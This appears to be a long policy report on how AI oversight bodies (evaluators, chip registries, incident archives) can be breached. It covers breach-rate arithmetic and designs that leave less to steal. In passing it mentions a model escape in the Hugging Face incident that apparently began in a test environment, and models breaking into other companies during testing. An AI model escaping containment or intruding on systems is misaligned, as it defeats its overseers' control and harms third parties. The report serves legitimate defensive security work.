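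Mercor, a company that recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to help train AI models, had confirmed a breach shortly before. On March 31, 2026, it said it was one of thousands of companies affected when someone tampered with a widely used piece of open-source software. An extortion group claimed to have taken about four terabytes of data, a figure Mercor did not confirm. It is not publicly known how long the intruders had access. Wired reported that Meta paused its work with Mercor, and that OpenAI was checking whether the breach had exposed its training data. OpenAI said the incident had not affected its users' data.

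Mercor's files existed mainly to help companies build AI, so the breach is weak evidence about the risk that oversight adds. It is still relevant because the same kinds of experts write and grade tests of dangerous abilities, often through similar contractors. Bloomberg also reported that the group using Mythos Preview had drawn on information exposed in the Mercor breach. The leak at one supplier had apparently helped outsiders gain access at another, although neither supplier held anything as valuable as the model's weights.

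A company can also expose the same material through carelessness. In June 2025 Business Insider found that Scale AI, another training-data company, had left thousands of pages of project documents open to anyone with the link. The documents included confidential instructions from Google, material about work for Meta and xAI, and contractors' personal details. Scale said it would investigate and turned off public sharing. Nobody showed that a competitor had read the documents, and it is not publicly known how long they had been open.

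There is no well-documented public case of outsiders stealing test records from an AI evaluator. That is mildly reassuring, but few organisations have done this work for more than three years, and an evaluator that failed to notice its own models breaking into other companies could also have missed the theft of its test records.

### The attempt on the chemical weapons inspectors

Inspectors in other fields have attracted capable attackers. On April 13, 2018, Dutch military intelligence caught four Russian intelligence officers beside the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Their rented car, parked at the hotel next door, had equipment in the boot for breaking into wireless networks. The Netherlands expelled the officers the same day and made the case public in October, but Russia said the trip was routine.

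The OPCW holds samples, laboratory results and declarations about countries' chemical industries. It had just confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent used against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and was about to send a team to investigate a suspected chemical attack in Syria. The Dutch stopped the officers before they got into the network. Russia most likely wanted to learn what the inspectors knew, or to find something that would discredit them. Secrets about making chemical weapons would have been of little use to Russia, which already had that expertise.

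The officers had planned to go on to Switzerland, where a government laboratory in Spiez analyses samples for the OPCW. They were also among the seven that the United States charged over the intrusions at the World Anti-Doping Agency and other organisations. The same team had targeted sports inspectors, chemical weapons inspectors and a laboratory that the weapons inspectors relied on. Evidence needs protection at every organisation that handles it, including those much smaller than the one that publishes the report.

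An AI evaluator could attract the same kind of interest. A government might want to know what a rival country's unreleased model can do, and a developer might want an early look at findings that could delay its product. A nonprofit evaluator in a shared office usually has nothing comparable to the national intelligence service that was watching the street outside the OPCW, and it may not know that anyone considers it a target.

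### Security and independence

Evaluators are usually much smaller than the companies they test, and developers have tended to overlook them. A developer can spend heavily on its own security and still give an unfiltered model to an evaluator whose network settings it has never checked. In April 2026 Anthropic began a company-wide effort to improve its security and moved about 150 product engineers to that and related work. In August it admitted that the effort had missed "evaluations—and third-party evaluations above all".

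Evaluators can test a model on the developer's premises or machines, where the developer's security team can monitor the sessions. This keeps at least one set of credentials off the evaluator's network. It does less to contain the model, since the Hugging Face escape apparently began in OpenAI's test environment.

The drawback is that the developer gains control over the evidence. In October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and received extensive private data. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep competitors from using confidential details to speed up their own work. This is a reasonable concern, since publishing a secret exposes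 it just as theft would. However, readers have to take METR's word for much of the argument.

METR had negotiated the right to tell readers whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether METR's findings depended on the removed material. The arrangement did not stop METR from disagreeing with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, contrary to Anthropic's view.

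Other reviews have had stricter terms. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of a lighter review of a different part of the same risk report. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they had not changed any conclusions. They expected different terms for future work. Fortune reported that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, to analyse only the events of July 7 to 13 in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's own report covered what came before and after, including the response, where a company has the most to gain from leaving things out.

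METR has broader access for its review of the four incidents. Anthropic agreed to provide transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to let employees share confidential information with the reviewers. This access makes the review more independent, but it also makes METR a more attractive target for intruders. A right to redact the final report doesn't reduce that risk, because it doesn't cover the notes METR's staff keep.

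Chemical weapons inspectors partly solve this problem by bringing their own equipment, which the host country may examine on arrival, and by analysing samples on site where possible so that nothing has to leave. An AI evaluator could bring its own test software into a developer's building. But a developer that examined the software could read the test questions, whereas examining a chemical instrument doesn't show the host what inspectors will find. The evaluator would have to write new questions for each visit or trust the developer not to train its models on the old ones.

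Stricter security rules could also reduce the number of evaluators. University groups may be unable to afford constant monitoring and several layers of isolation. If they drop out, the work goes to a few well-funded companies that developers pay. Anthropic's conditions for outside testers are sensible, but they let the developer decide who is secure enough to examine its models. In a US Senate letter about Meta's incident, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards and containment requirements instead. A developer could still refuse access to an evaluator that met a public standard, but it would find it harder to give security as the reason.

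## Estimating how much risk an oversight system adds

Nobody can predict whether intruders will get into a particular registry or evaluator, but the history of similar systems gives a rough yearly chance of a breach. Multiplying that chance by the damage a breach would do gives the expected yearly harm, which can be compared with the good the system does each year. Most of the difficulty is in finding reliable estimates for this calculation.

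### From a count of breaches to a yearly chance

A system-year is one system running for one year. If *k* breaches were discovered in *T* system-years, each system's yearly breach rate is about *k/T*. The chance that a system goes *m* years without a breach is e^(−rate × *m*), where e is about 2.718, so the chance of at least one breach is 1 − e^(−rate × *m*).

In an invented example, 20 databases ran for ten years each and suffered six breaches between them. Six breaches in 200 system-years is 3% a year. Over ten years, one such database has about a one in four chance of a breach:

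1 − e^(−0.03 × 10) ≈ 26%.

A government that runs five of them, each independent of the others, will probably see at least one breach in that time:

1 − e^(−0.03 × 10 × 5) ≈ 78%.

This estimate is imprecise because it is based on only six breaches. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 1.1% to 6.5% a year, so the chance of a breach at one database over ten years could be anywhere from 10% to 48%.

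Even that range is too narrow, because the formula assumes that breaches arrive at a steady rate rather than in bunches. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) tested this assumption on almost 13 years of breaches that each exposed more than 10,000 identities. If breaches arrived at a steady rate, the variance of the counts (a measure of their spread) would equal their average, but it was twice the average at the start of the period and 3.5 times the average at the end. *Forecast Relative Error Decomposition* (2024) also found that the variance exceeded the average in American breaches reported between 2005 and 2022. If three of the six invented breaches came from one faulty product, the six are closer to four pieces of evidence than to six.

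The breach rate may be above zero even if no breaches have been recorded. The chance of no breaches in *T* system-years is e^(−rate × *T*). This falls to 5% when the rate is about 3/*T*, so statisticians use 3/*T* as a 95% upper bound on the rate. Suppose 20 AI evaluators have each worked for three years without a known theft of test records. With 60 system-years, the upper bound is 5% a year for each evaluator, or a 39% chance of at least one theft over ten years.

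Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using the upper bound as the estimate, though cautious, can lead to bad choices when the number goes into a later decision. An agency choosing between a new custodian with an upper bound of 5% and an old one with a known rate of 3% would pick the old one, even if the new one was probably safer. They conclude that "it is better to be candid than conservative" and recommend using whatever else is known, such as the quality of the new custodian's security staff.

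### What breach histories leave out

The American chemical security database ran for about 16.6 years before the break-in of January 2024, which is a rate of 6% a year. But people study that database largely because someone broke into it. Adding NASA's aviation reporting system, which has run for 50 years with no known leak of a reporter's identity, lowers the rate to one breach in 66.6 system-years, or 1.5% a year.

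Two systems are far too few for a real estimate, and NASA's is unusual because it returns reporters' names. But they show how much the choice of examples matters. A list drawn from headlines includes few systems without known breaches, so *T* is too small and the estimated rate is too high. To avoid this, a researcher would have to list all comparable systems before checking which had been breached. Most of them would probably have no known breaches.

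Unnoticed breaches, by contrast, make the estimate too low. Criminals who want a ransom have to announce themselves, but spies prefer to stay hidden. In 2026 the Department of Homeland Security twice dismissed signs of an intruder in its information-sharing network as a false alarm before confirming the breach (DiMolfetta, 2026, *DHS network intrusion was twice ruled a false positive before breach confirmed*). If victims notice only half of all intrusions, the invented rate of 3% should be 6%, and the ten-year chance rises from 26% to 45%.

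Some breaches also come to light years late, which makes recent years look safer than they were. *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* (2023) found that the delay may change over time, and that ignoring this can lead analysts to underestimate how often breaches happen. There is no reason to expect the errors from headlines and hidden breaches to cancel out.

The definition of an incident can affect the count even more. American federal agencies reported 32,211 information security incidents in the 2023 fiscal year, according to *Cybersecurity* by GAO, Congress's audit office. Most were minor, according to ExecutiveGov's *Latest FISMA Report Shows Increase in Cyber Incident Reports in FY 2023*. Agencies classed only 11 as major, or about one in 2,900, according to Government Executive's *Feds saw more cyberattacks but better detection last year, FISMA report says*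 (2024). People who disagree about whether government databases are safe can each quote the count that suits them. Turning either count into a rate requires dividing it by the number of systems.

The phone company Verizon publishes the best-known yearly study of breaches, using cases from almost a hundred contributors. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) defines an incident as any event that compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, and a breach as an incident with confirmed disclosure to someone unauthorised. By these definitions, the chemical database had an incident but not a breach, because investigators never confirmed that anyone took the files.

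Between October 2024 and November 2025, Verizon recorded 3,634 incidents in public administration worldwide, 2,410 of which were breaches. Insiders were involved in 44% of those breaches, often because they had sent a letter or email to the wrong person. Such mistakes are poor evidence about whether a spy could copy a register of chips. Verizon also didn't count the government bodies that had no breach, so its data are more useful for learning how breaches happen than how often.

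Recent American cases give little reason to expect a new AI registry to be safer than the average government system. In November 2026 FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes bureau, took some systems offline after an intrusion. Investigators had no evidence that the intruder had reached FinCEN's database of company owners (Greig, 2026, *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident*), which holds much the same ownership information that data centres must now collect about their customers. The CIA and FBI had also recently been breached (Bracken, 2026, *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*). Over 75% of federal civilian agencies missed a deadline for securing their cloud services (Starks, 2026, *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders*).

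### How AI changes old rates

Most published breach figures cover the period before AI became very good at finding software flaws. Verizon's latest data end in November 2025, five months before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview.

Since then, both sides have sped up. The number of newly disclosed flaws rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Google research described by Greig (2026) in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*. Google counted 141 flaws that attackers had exploited in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025, a rise of about two thirds in the yearly rate. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* also describes a tool for attacking a previously unknown flaw, the first such tool that Google believes someone developed with AI. Google thinks it may have stopped the attacker from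 using the tool widely.

The increase in disclosed flaws is partly good news, because defenders found many of them first. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which uses AI to look for flaws in important software, had produced more than 23,000 findings by late July, although only 126 had reached the public catalogue of flaws. The security company VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI in the first half of the year, or 1.3%, which is about the same rate as for other flaws. But none of the major AI programmes for finding flaws had run for the whole half-year, according to CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026).

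Organisations are taking longer to repair flaws even as attackers exploit them sooner. VulnCheck found that the average time between a flaw's publication and its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in early 2026. Verizon reports that the median time organisations took to fully repair the flaws known to be under attack rose from 32 days to 43. VulnCheck's average is still well over two months, though the fastest attacks may match the claim in Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) that AI is speeding attacks up from months to hours.

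Attackers used AI in one in four breaches over the past year, according to IBM figures in Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026). Many of those breaches might have happened without it, so this figure isn't enough to calculate a higher rate. For now, it is sensible to repeat any calculation using half and double the old rate. For the invented databases, this gives a ten-year chance of 14% to 45%. The higher figure seems more likely for a small evaluator or state agency that is slow to install security updates, and the lower one for a large company that uses AI to search its own systems.

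AI may also make some stolen records more damaging. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer who reported that AI agents could find a flaw in open-source software from only a rough idea of what it was about. Leaving technical details out of a first incident report protects less if an attacker's AI can work them out. The programmer's case involved code that anyone can read, so the danger is probably smaller for a model whose weights are secret.

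### Five systems and one vendor

The 78% figure for five databases assumed that they were independent, which is often untrue. A third party played a part in 48% of the breaches in Verizon's 2026 data, up from 30% a year earlier and 15% the year before that, according to Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025) for the earlier rise. The broad definition includes flaws in a supplier's software as well as break-ins at the supplier. The share was 36% in public administration and 55% among small and medium-sized businesses, a group that includes many private evaluators.

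Suppose each of the five hypothetical databases still has a 3% yearly chance of exposure, but some or all of that chance comes from a shared vendor whose breach would expose all five.

| Source of the risk | At least one of five exposed within ten years | All five exposed within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Each database's own weaknesses | 78% | 0.1% |
| Half from the databases, half from the vendor | 59% | 14% |
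| The vendor alone | 26% | 26% |

Every row has the same average of 1.5 exposures over ten years. Sharing a vendor makes two outcomes much more likely: a decade without any breach, and a leak of all five collections. If five leaks do five times the damage of one, the government has no reason to prefer either arrangement. A vendor may also be more secure than five agencies working alone. If the vendor had a 1% chance of being breached each year and there were no other weaknesses, the chance of any breach in ten years would be under 10%. But a vendor that guards five collections is a more attractive target than any one agency, so a rate measured before it took on all five may be too low.

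### Records that reveal more together

Five leaks can do more than five times the damage of one when each record fills gaps in the others. Suppose an intruder has a data centre operator's customer list, which shows that a certain AI developer rents 20,000 chips but not what it uses them for. A stolen chip log shows that 20,000 chips in one of the operator's halls ran at full load from February to the end of May, but doesn't name the customer. An anonymised incident report describes a developer that discovered in June that its newest model was hiding gaps in a monitoring log. Together, these records could let the intruder infer which developer the report describes.

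With all three, the intruder can make a good guess at which developer has just trained a new model, in which building, and what is wrong with it. The developer's name appears only in the customer list, and the weakness only in the incident report. Even properly removing the name from that report may not protect the developer, because the identifying details are in other people's files. The theft of American background checks similarly endangered CIA officers whose own records were stored elsewhere.

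As an invented example, a leak of any one of the three records would do $10 million of damage, and a leak of all three would do $100 million. If the three systems are independent and each has a 3% chance of a breach per year, the chance that all three leak within ten years is 1.8%. If all the risk comes from one shared vendor, the chance is 26%.

An agency's chip log becomes more dangerous once someone steals the operator's customer list, even though nothing at the agency has changed. An agency that assesses only its own record will miss this added risk. The added risk shrinks if the records are from different years, because customers move and chips change hands. Attackers also need all the files, whether they obtain them directly or buy them from one another, and something to match them on, such as a date or an unusual number of chips.

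### Weighing added risk against harm prevented

An oversight system's added risk is the yearly chance of a compromise times the resulting loss, after subtracting the loss that copies held elsewhere already make likely:

added risk per year = *p* × (*L* − *E*).

Here *p* is the chance of a compromise, *L* is the loss if it happens, and *E* is the loss expected from other copies of the information even without the system. If the information is public, *E* equals *L* and the system adds no risk. If the only other copy has a 2% yearly chance of theft, *E* is 2% of *L*. A second copy with the same 2% chance then adds an expected yearly loss of 0.02 × 0.98 × *L*, or 1.96% of *L*.

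The common defence that the material already exists is therefore strong when anyone can get the material, but weak when its current owner guards it well.

The loss from a breach includes harm to people outside the breached organisation. IBM's 2026 study put the average cost of a breach at $6 million, up from $4.99 million a year earlier. That figure covers the organisation's own costs, such as investigating the breach and losing customers, but leaves out most of the harm to people whose records leak or whom the thieves later attack. The loss may also come from falsified records or a shutdown instead of a theft, and each of these needs its own estimate.

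The two cases below use invented figures. The first is a government record of where chips are kept. Most are in large data centres that outsiders can already find. The second is a state archive where a developer must file full instructions for reproducing flaws it has not yet fixed. The developer also keeps a copy, which has a 2% chance of being stolen each year.

| | Chip location record | Archive of unrepaired flaws |
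|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of compromise (*p*) | 3% | 3% |
| Loss if compromised (*L*) | $100 million | $500 million |
| Loss to expect anyway (*E*) | $80 million | $10 million |
| Added risk per year | $0.6 million | $14.7 million |
| Harm prevented per year | $2 million | $5 million |
| Worth having? | Yes | No |

The result in the first case depends on what outsiders already know. If all the locations were secret, *E* would be zero, the added risk would be $3 million a year, and the record would do more harm than good.

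The second depends on whether the reports include the instructions. Without them, the loss might fall to $50 million and the added risk to about $1.5 million a year. The archive would then be worth having, as long as officials could prevent nearly as much harm with the shorter reports.

The breach rate doesn't change the conclusion in either case, although people argue about it most. The chip record would still be worth having at 6.5% a year, the top of the range for the invented databases, even though it would add $1.3 million of risk. The archive would add $5.4 million of risk even at 1.1%, the bottom of the range, and would still not be worth having. The rate could change the conclusion if other figures were different, and the chip record would no longer be worth having if the rate rose above 10%. But an agency with only a rough idea of its breach rate may still be able to make a sound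 decision by looking closely at what it plans to collect.

The harm prevented is the least certain number in both cases. If the archive had a one in 1,000 chance each year of preventing a $100 billion accident, it would be worth $100 million a year on average, enough to justify it even with the instructions. If the chance were one in 100,000, the benefit would be only $1 million a year. No breach history can show which chance is closer to the truth. The loss from a stolen model that could help someone make a biological weapon is uncertain for the same reason.

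Breaches are also easier to count than the attacks that oversight prevents, which biases the comparison against oversight. Investigators could date the intrusion into the chemical database and count the people in its vetting records, but nobody can count the attacks that better fences at a plant prevented.

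## Designs that leave less to steal or misuse

A custodian can often reduce the harm a breach would cause by holding less information. In the hypothetical archive of unrepaired flaws, leaving out the instructions for reproducing them cut the added risk from $14.7 million a year to about $1.5 million. To do as well through better defences alone, the state would have had to reduce the yearly chance of a breach from 3% to about 0.3%.

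### Collecting less and deleting sooner

American banks have had to verify new customers' identities since 2003, but a bank that checks a passport needs to keep only a description of it, including its number and dates. An AI company could keep even less, such as a dated note that an employee checked the customer's citizenship. But the company could not re-examine the passport if police later suspected a forgery, and inspectors would have to trust that the employee had looked at it.

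Chip records can be reduced in the same way. Export officials mostly need to know that a chip is not in a forbidden country, and Scher and Thiergart note that remote checks could reveal only a chip's general location. The server that times a chip's replies could send officials a yes or a no and discard the timings. Officials would then miss a move between two warehouses in Malaysia, which may be the first step in smuggling, so they would depend more on site visits.

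A registry can also keep less precise records. An intruder will find it harder to match a stolen chip log to a customer listed as having 10,000 to 50,000 chips than to one listed as having 20,000. Giving the same customer a different reference number in each system removes another way to link the files.

Gun sales provide unusually good evidence of how deleting records hinders investigations. The FBI checks buyers' backgrounds for gun dealers, and since 2004 it has had to destroy the identifying details of approved buyers within 24 hours, because Congress did not want the checks to become a registry of gun owners. Congress's audit office studied the likely effect of next-day deletion in 2002, when the FBI could keep these records for 90 days. Over six months, the FBI had used them to start retrieving guns in 235 cases where the dealer should not have made the sale. It could not have started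 228 of those retrievals if the records had been deleted the next day. An AI registry that deleted its files as quickly would probably be almost useless for investigations, since officials may not learn about a prohibited customer for months.

How well deletion protects people also depends on how soon the custodian notices an intruder. If a registry adds *n* files a year and keeps each for *R* years, an intruder who reads everything for *D* years sees about *n* × (*R* + *D*) files. The table assumes 1,000 new files a year.

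| How long the registry keeps each file | Files seen if the intruder stays two days | Files seen if the intruder stays a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 10,005 | 11,000 |
| Two years | 2,005 | 3,000 |
| 30 days | 88 | 1,082 |

Shortening retention from two years to 30 days cuts the loss by 96% if the custodian catches the intruder within two days, but by only 64% if detection takes a year, which is roughly how long it took at Mozilla and the Office of Personnel Management.

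Early deletion can destroy evidence, but investigators can prevent some of that loss. American law already lets them ask phone and internet companies to preserve existing records for 90 days while they seek a court order. With a similar power, an AI regulator could let most files be deleted on schedule and preserve the few that looked suspicious. The deletion rule would also have to cover backups and support tickets, and require deletion when the programme itself ends. The chemical security database still held its files six months after its legal authority lapsed.

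### Fingerprints of model weights

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short number of fixed length, called a hash. A common one, SHA-256, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single weight in a model gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can in practice recover a file from its hash or find two files with the same hash.

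A tester can record which version of a model it tested by keeping only a 32-byte hash of the weights, which is worthless to a thief. Suppose a tester examines a model in March, computes the hash of its weights on the developer's machines, and publishes the hash with the results. In October the model causes an accident, and the developer claims that it was the version that passed. Investigators compute the hash of the weights in service and compare it with the published one. A match supports the developer's claim.

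Software makers have long published hashes so that users can check their downloads, and police examiners use them to show that nobody has altered a seized disk. They have some drawbacks for AI oversight. Nobody can rebuild a model from its hash, so investigators still depend on the developer to keep the weights. A tiny update changes the hash as much as a complete retraining does, so testers need a new one for every version. The developer would also have to record hashes of its safety filters and standing instructions, because changing those can make a tested model behave differently even if the weights stay the same.

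Hashing also does little to hide short or predictable information. In 2014 New York City released records of 173 million taxi trips in which hashes replaced the taxis' and drivers' licence numbers. There were so few possible numbers that a software developer could hash them all and recover the originals within hours. A registry that stored plain hashes of passport numbers would have the same weakness. It would need to mix a secret key into each hash, and someone would have to guard that key.

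### Proving a fact without showing the data

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) defines a zero-knowledge proof as a way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else about it. In a common illustration, a colour-blind inspector holds a red ball and a green ball that look identical to her. She puts them behind her back, swaps them or doesn't, shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. Someone who can see the colours is always right, while someone bluffing about two identical balls would be right half the time, so the bluffer's chance of giving 20 correct answers in a row is (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million. The inspector is then convinced that the colours differ, but still doesn't know which ball is red.

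Identity checks are the most advanced use of zero-knowledge proofs. A government signs a digital ID, and the holder's phone proves that a validly signed ID contains a certain fact, such as an age over 18. In September, Shelat (2026) announced in *Our latest Linux Foundation Europe donation* that Google was handing its software for such proofs to an independent foundation. EU rules encourage member states to build the technique into their digital identity wallets, according to Google's *Opening up ‘Zero-Knowledge Proof’ technology to promote privacy in age assurance*. The European Commission has an age-checking app with the same aim. According to the Commission's description in W3C's *Digital Wallets Age Verification*, people set up the app with a passport or ID card and then prove their age without revealing anything else.

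With a digital ID that included citizenship, Anthropic could have complied with the June 2026 order without collecting passports, at least for users whose governments issue such IDs. But if one of those users later misused a model, Anthropic would know only that some eligible citizen had done it. That is a serious loss for models with advanced hacking abilities, so a developer would probably still want names.

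The app itself can also fail. Amprazis (2026), in *Επαλήθευση ηλικίας στην ΕΕ*, reported that a security researcher claims to have bypassed the EU's app twice. A company that never sees a passport may still log the user's internet address and payment card. Barnett (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs Aren’t Age Verification Silver Bullets*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned against treating zero-knowledge proofs as a full answer to the privacy problems of age checks.

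The technique could prove that a chip's coordinates lie inside Malaysia without revealing them, but it could not solve the harder problem of showing that the coordinates are correct. They would have to come from a trusted measurement, and whoever made it would already know roughly where the chip was. A yes-or-no answer from the timing server gives most of the same privacy with much less mathematics.

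Proofs about AI models are possible but slow to produce. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) reviewed the published systems in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. One takes close to 15 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion weights processed about 2,000 tokens correctly. Checking a proof usually takes seconds at most. Another proves how well a fixed model does on inputs an auditor picks, and takes 131 seconds for 512 tokens with a model of the same size. A test of 1,000 questions that long would occupy one chip for about a day and a half, which a developer could easily afford. Leading models are far larger, though, and the proof covers only part of the calculation.

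Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, classed proofs of a model's answers as needing roughly five to ten more years of research, and found that none of four major vendors offered them. That timeline may be too pessimistic, because Xia and colleagues also list a company that reports proving 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion weights, about 20 times faster than the system that needs 15 minutes. The comparison is rough because the security settings and chips differ.

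Training is much harder to prove. Xia and colleagues estimate that proving one step of a light form of retraining takes about a thousand times as much computation as the step itself. At that ratio, the proof for a three-month training run would take 250 years on the same machines. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a method in which the developer commits to fingerprints of its data and weights, then proves particular facts about them only when an auditor asks. However, the developer must still provide an initial proof that the weights came from that data. And no proof about a declared training run can rule out another run done in secret. For the next few years, inspectors will probably learn more about training from visits and interviews than from proofs.

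### Watching without the power to act

O'Gara and colleagues warn that merely having the power to monitor chips or enforce rules would probably make an agency a target. One remedy is to build monitoring systems that can't also send commands. American nuclear plants use devices that let data flow out of their control systems but not back in. Staff in the office can read temperatures, but an intruder who takes over an office computer can't send a command to the reactor. Viasat's attackers faced no such barrier, because the system that managed customers' modems could also change them. Separation slows enforcement, since a regulator who sees a violation has to ask someone else to stop it.

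This advice is in tension with another suggestion from O'Gara and colleagues, that chips could enforce agreed rules themselves so that regulators need less data. That would protect owners' secrets, but it would also build the power to stop work into every chip. It may be the better design for a company that fears spies, but a hospital that fears an outage would prefer a chip that reports too much and can't be stopped.

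When someone must be able to act, the designer can require several people to agree first. O'Gara and colleagues propose chips that reject any update to their controls unless several countries have approved it. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names, has used a similar arrangement since 2010 for the master key that vouches for the internet's central directory of addresses. Staff can use the key only if at least three of seven outside volunteers take part. In February 2020 a session for using the key took place four days late because a safe would not open, but ICANN had left enough time for the delay not to matter. An agency trying to stop a dangerous training run might not have four days, so it would need substitutes for anyone who could not attend.

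Access logs help against insiders, who can misuse files without breaking in. In Estonia, citizens can see online which public bodies have looked up their records. If a developer could likewise see who had opened its incident reports, it might notice an unexpected reader sooner than a busy agency would. The log has to be stored where the staff it records can't edit it. It also needs protection, because it shows which companies officials are investigating.

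### Testing before the system is compulsory

Baker and colleagues want pilot programmes and attacks by friendly experts before governments rely on any of the verification technology they describe. Switzerland shows the value of testing early. In 2019 Swiss Post published the code of a new online voting system and invited outsiders to attack it. Three researchers found a flaw in the mathematical proof meant to show that nobody had changed the votes. Whoever ran the servers could have altered votes and still produced a proof that passed the check. Swiss Post withdrew the system, rebuilt it and returned to real elections in 2023.

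The flaw was in the part that let outsiders check the count while keeping voters' ballots secret, which is closely related to the zero-knowledge proofs above. A locked filing cabinet is less private, but most officials can tell whether it is locked, whereas an agency that buys a proof system has to rely on the very few people who can check it. The same caution applies to secure enclaves, the protected areas of a chip that could let auditors test a model without copying it. O'Gara and colleagues note that existing enclaves have flaws that can leak information.

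### Security duties for the overseers

Most AI laws have more to say about the security of developers than about that of the people who check them.

| Overseer | What the rules require | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| EU and national authorities under the AI Act | Request only what they strictly need, protect it, delete it after use | The article sets no deadline for telling a developer about a leak |
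| Companies that certify high-risk AI systems in the EU | Meet "suitable cybersecurity requirements" | What counts as suitable |
| US federal agencies, and contractors that run systems for them | Maintain a security programme; tell Congress about a major incident within seven days | How soon to warn companies whose secrets leaked |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Protect reports on internal use and limit who reads them | Equivalent protection for other incident reports; what happens to the files if the law lapses |
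| New York's new office | May weigh security risks before sharing reports | Whether it has to |
| UK AI Security Institute | Its own policy since the July 2026 incidents: justify internet access and monitor tests | Nothing in an AI statute binds it to keep the policy |
| Private evaluators in the United States | Mostly what developers put in contracts, such as Anthropic's isolation rules | A public minimum standard |

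Warning people after a breach is the weakest part of these arrangements. Privacy law requires some warnings. In the EU, an organisation that loses personal data normally has 72 hours to tell the data protection authority, and must tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. But these rules don't cover a description of how to make a model misbehave, because it contains no personal data. If someone steals such a description from a regulator, the developer may be the only one able to fix the problem, yet could be among the last to hear. CISA was similarly slow to warn chemical companies in writing.

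The EU's deadlines for reporting theft are also one-sided. A developer that signs the code of practice has five days to tell the AI Office about a theft of its weights, but the AI Act's confidentiality article sets no deadline for overseers to tell developers about a theft. Other EU security laws may fill part of that gap. Giving overseers the same five days would add little burden, and writing the rule into each AI testing contract would extend it to private evaluators.

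### When the cryptography gets old

Nearly all these designs depend on encryption, signatures or hashes that will eventually need replacing. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They did not name the algorithms. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. Both plan to move their systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

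The two companies and the officials they briefed now hold a description of unfixed flaws that may be worth more to a spy than anything Mozilla or Microsoft lost. The companies have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods. Unlike most of those who hold such a list, they can't fix the flaws themselves, because the algorithms run in other people's systems worldwide.

For an oversight registry, the main danger is to encrypted records that attackers have already copied. The National Security Agency warned that adversaries are "already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once the capabilities become available", in an advisory reproduced in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026). Re-encrypting the registry's own files does not protect those copies. If a record must stay secret for *s* years and the registry needs *m* years to change its encryption,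 the old method has to last at least *s* + *m* years. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that an executive order earlier this year moved the federal deadline for the change from 2035 to 2030. An agency that only just meets the deadline may send a list of chip sites under the old encryption in 2030. If the sites stay sensitive for ten years, that encryption has to hold until 2040. Deleting the agency's own list in 2032 would not remove copies that attackers had already taken, but the agency could avoid the risk by never collecting the addresses.

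Replacing a cryptographic algorithm usually takes much longer than planned. Barker, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* that the move from the encryption standard Triple DES to its successor took 23 years. Researchers found a weakness in SHA-1, a widely used hash, in 2005, and the US government now recommends abandoning it completely by the end of 2030. A weak hash would be a particular problem for fingerprints of model weights, because a developer that could construct two models with the same hash could submit the safer one for testing and sell the other. Testers can guard against this by recording two hashes from unrelated algorithms, or by hashing the preserved weights with a new algorithm while the old hash is still secure.

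Chips are harder to update than files. Barker and colleagues point out that a device with a fixed key size has to be replaced when that size becomes too small. An AI chip sold in 2027 may still be working in 2032. If its permanent, factory-set code accepts only one kind of signature, anyone who learned to forge that signature could license smuggled chips or switch off legitimate ones, and no update would fix the flaw. Designers also need to leave room for larger signatures, because a signature under one of the new standards takes up 2,420 bytes, about six times as much as an older one of similar strength.

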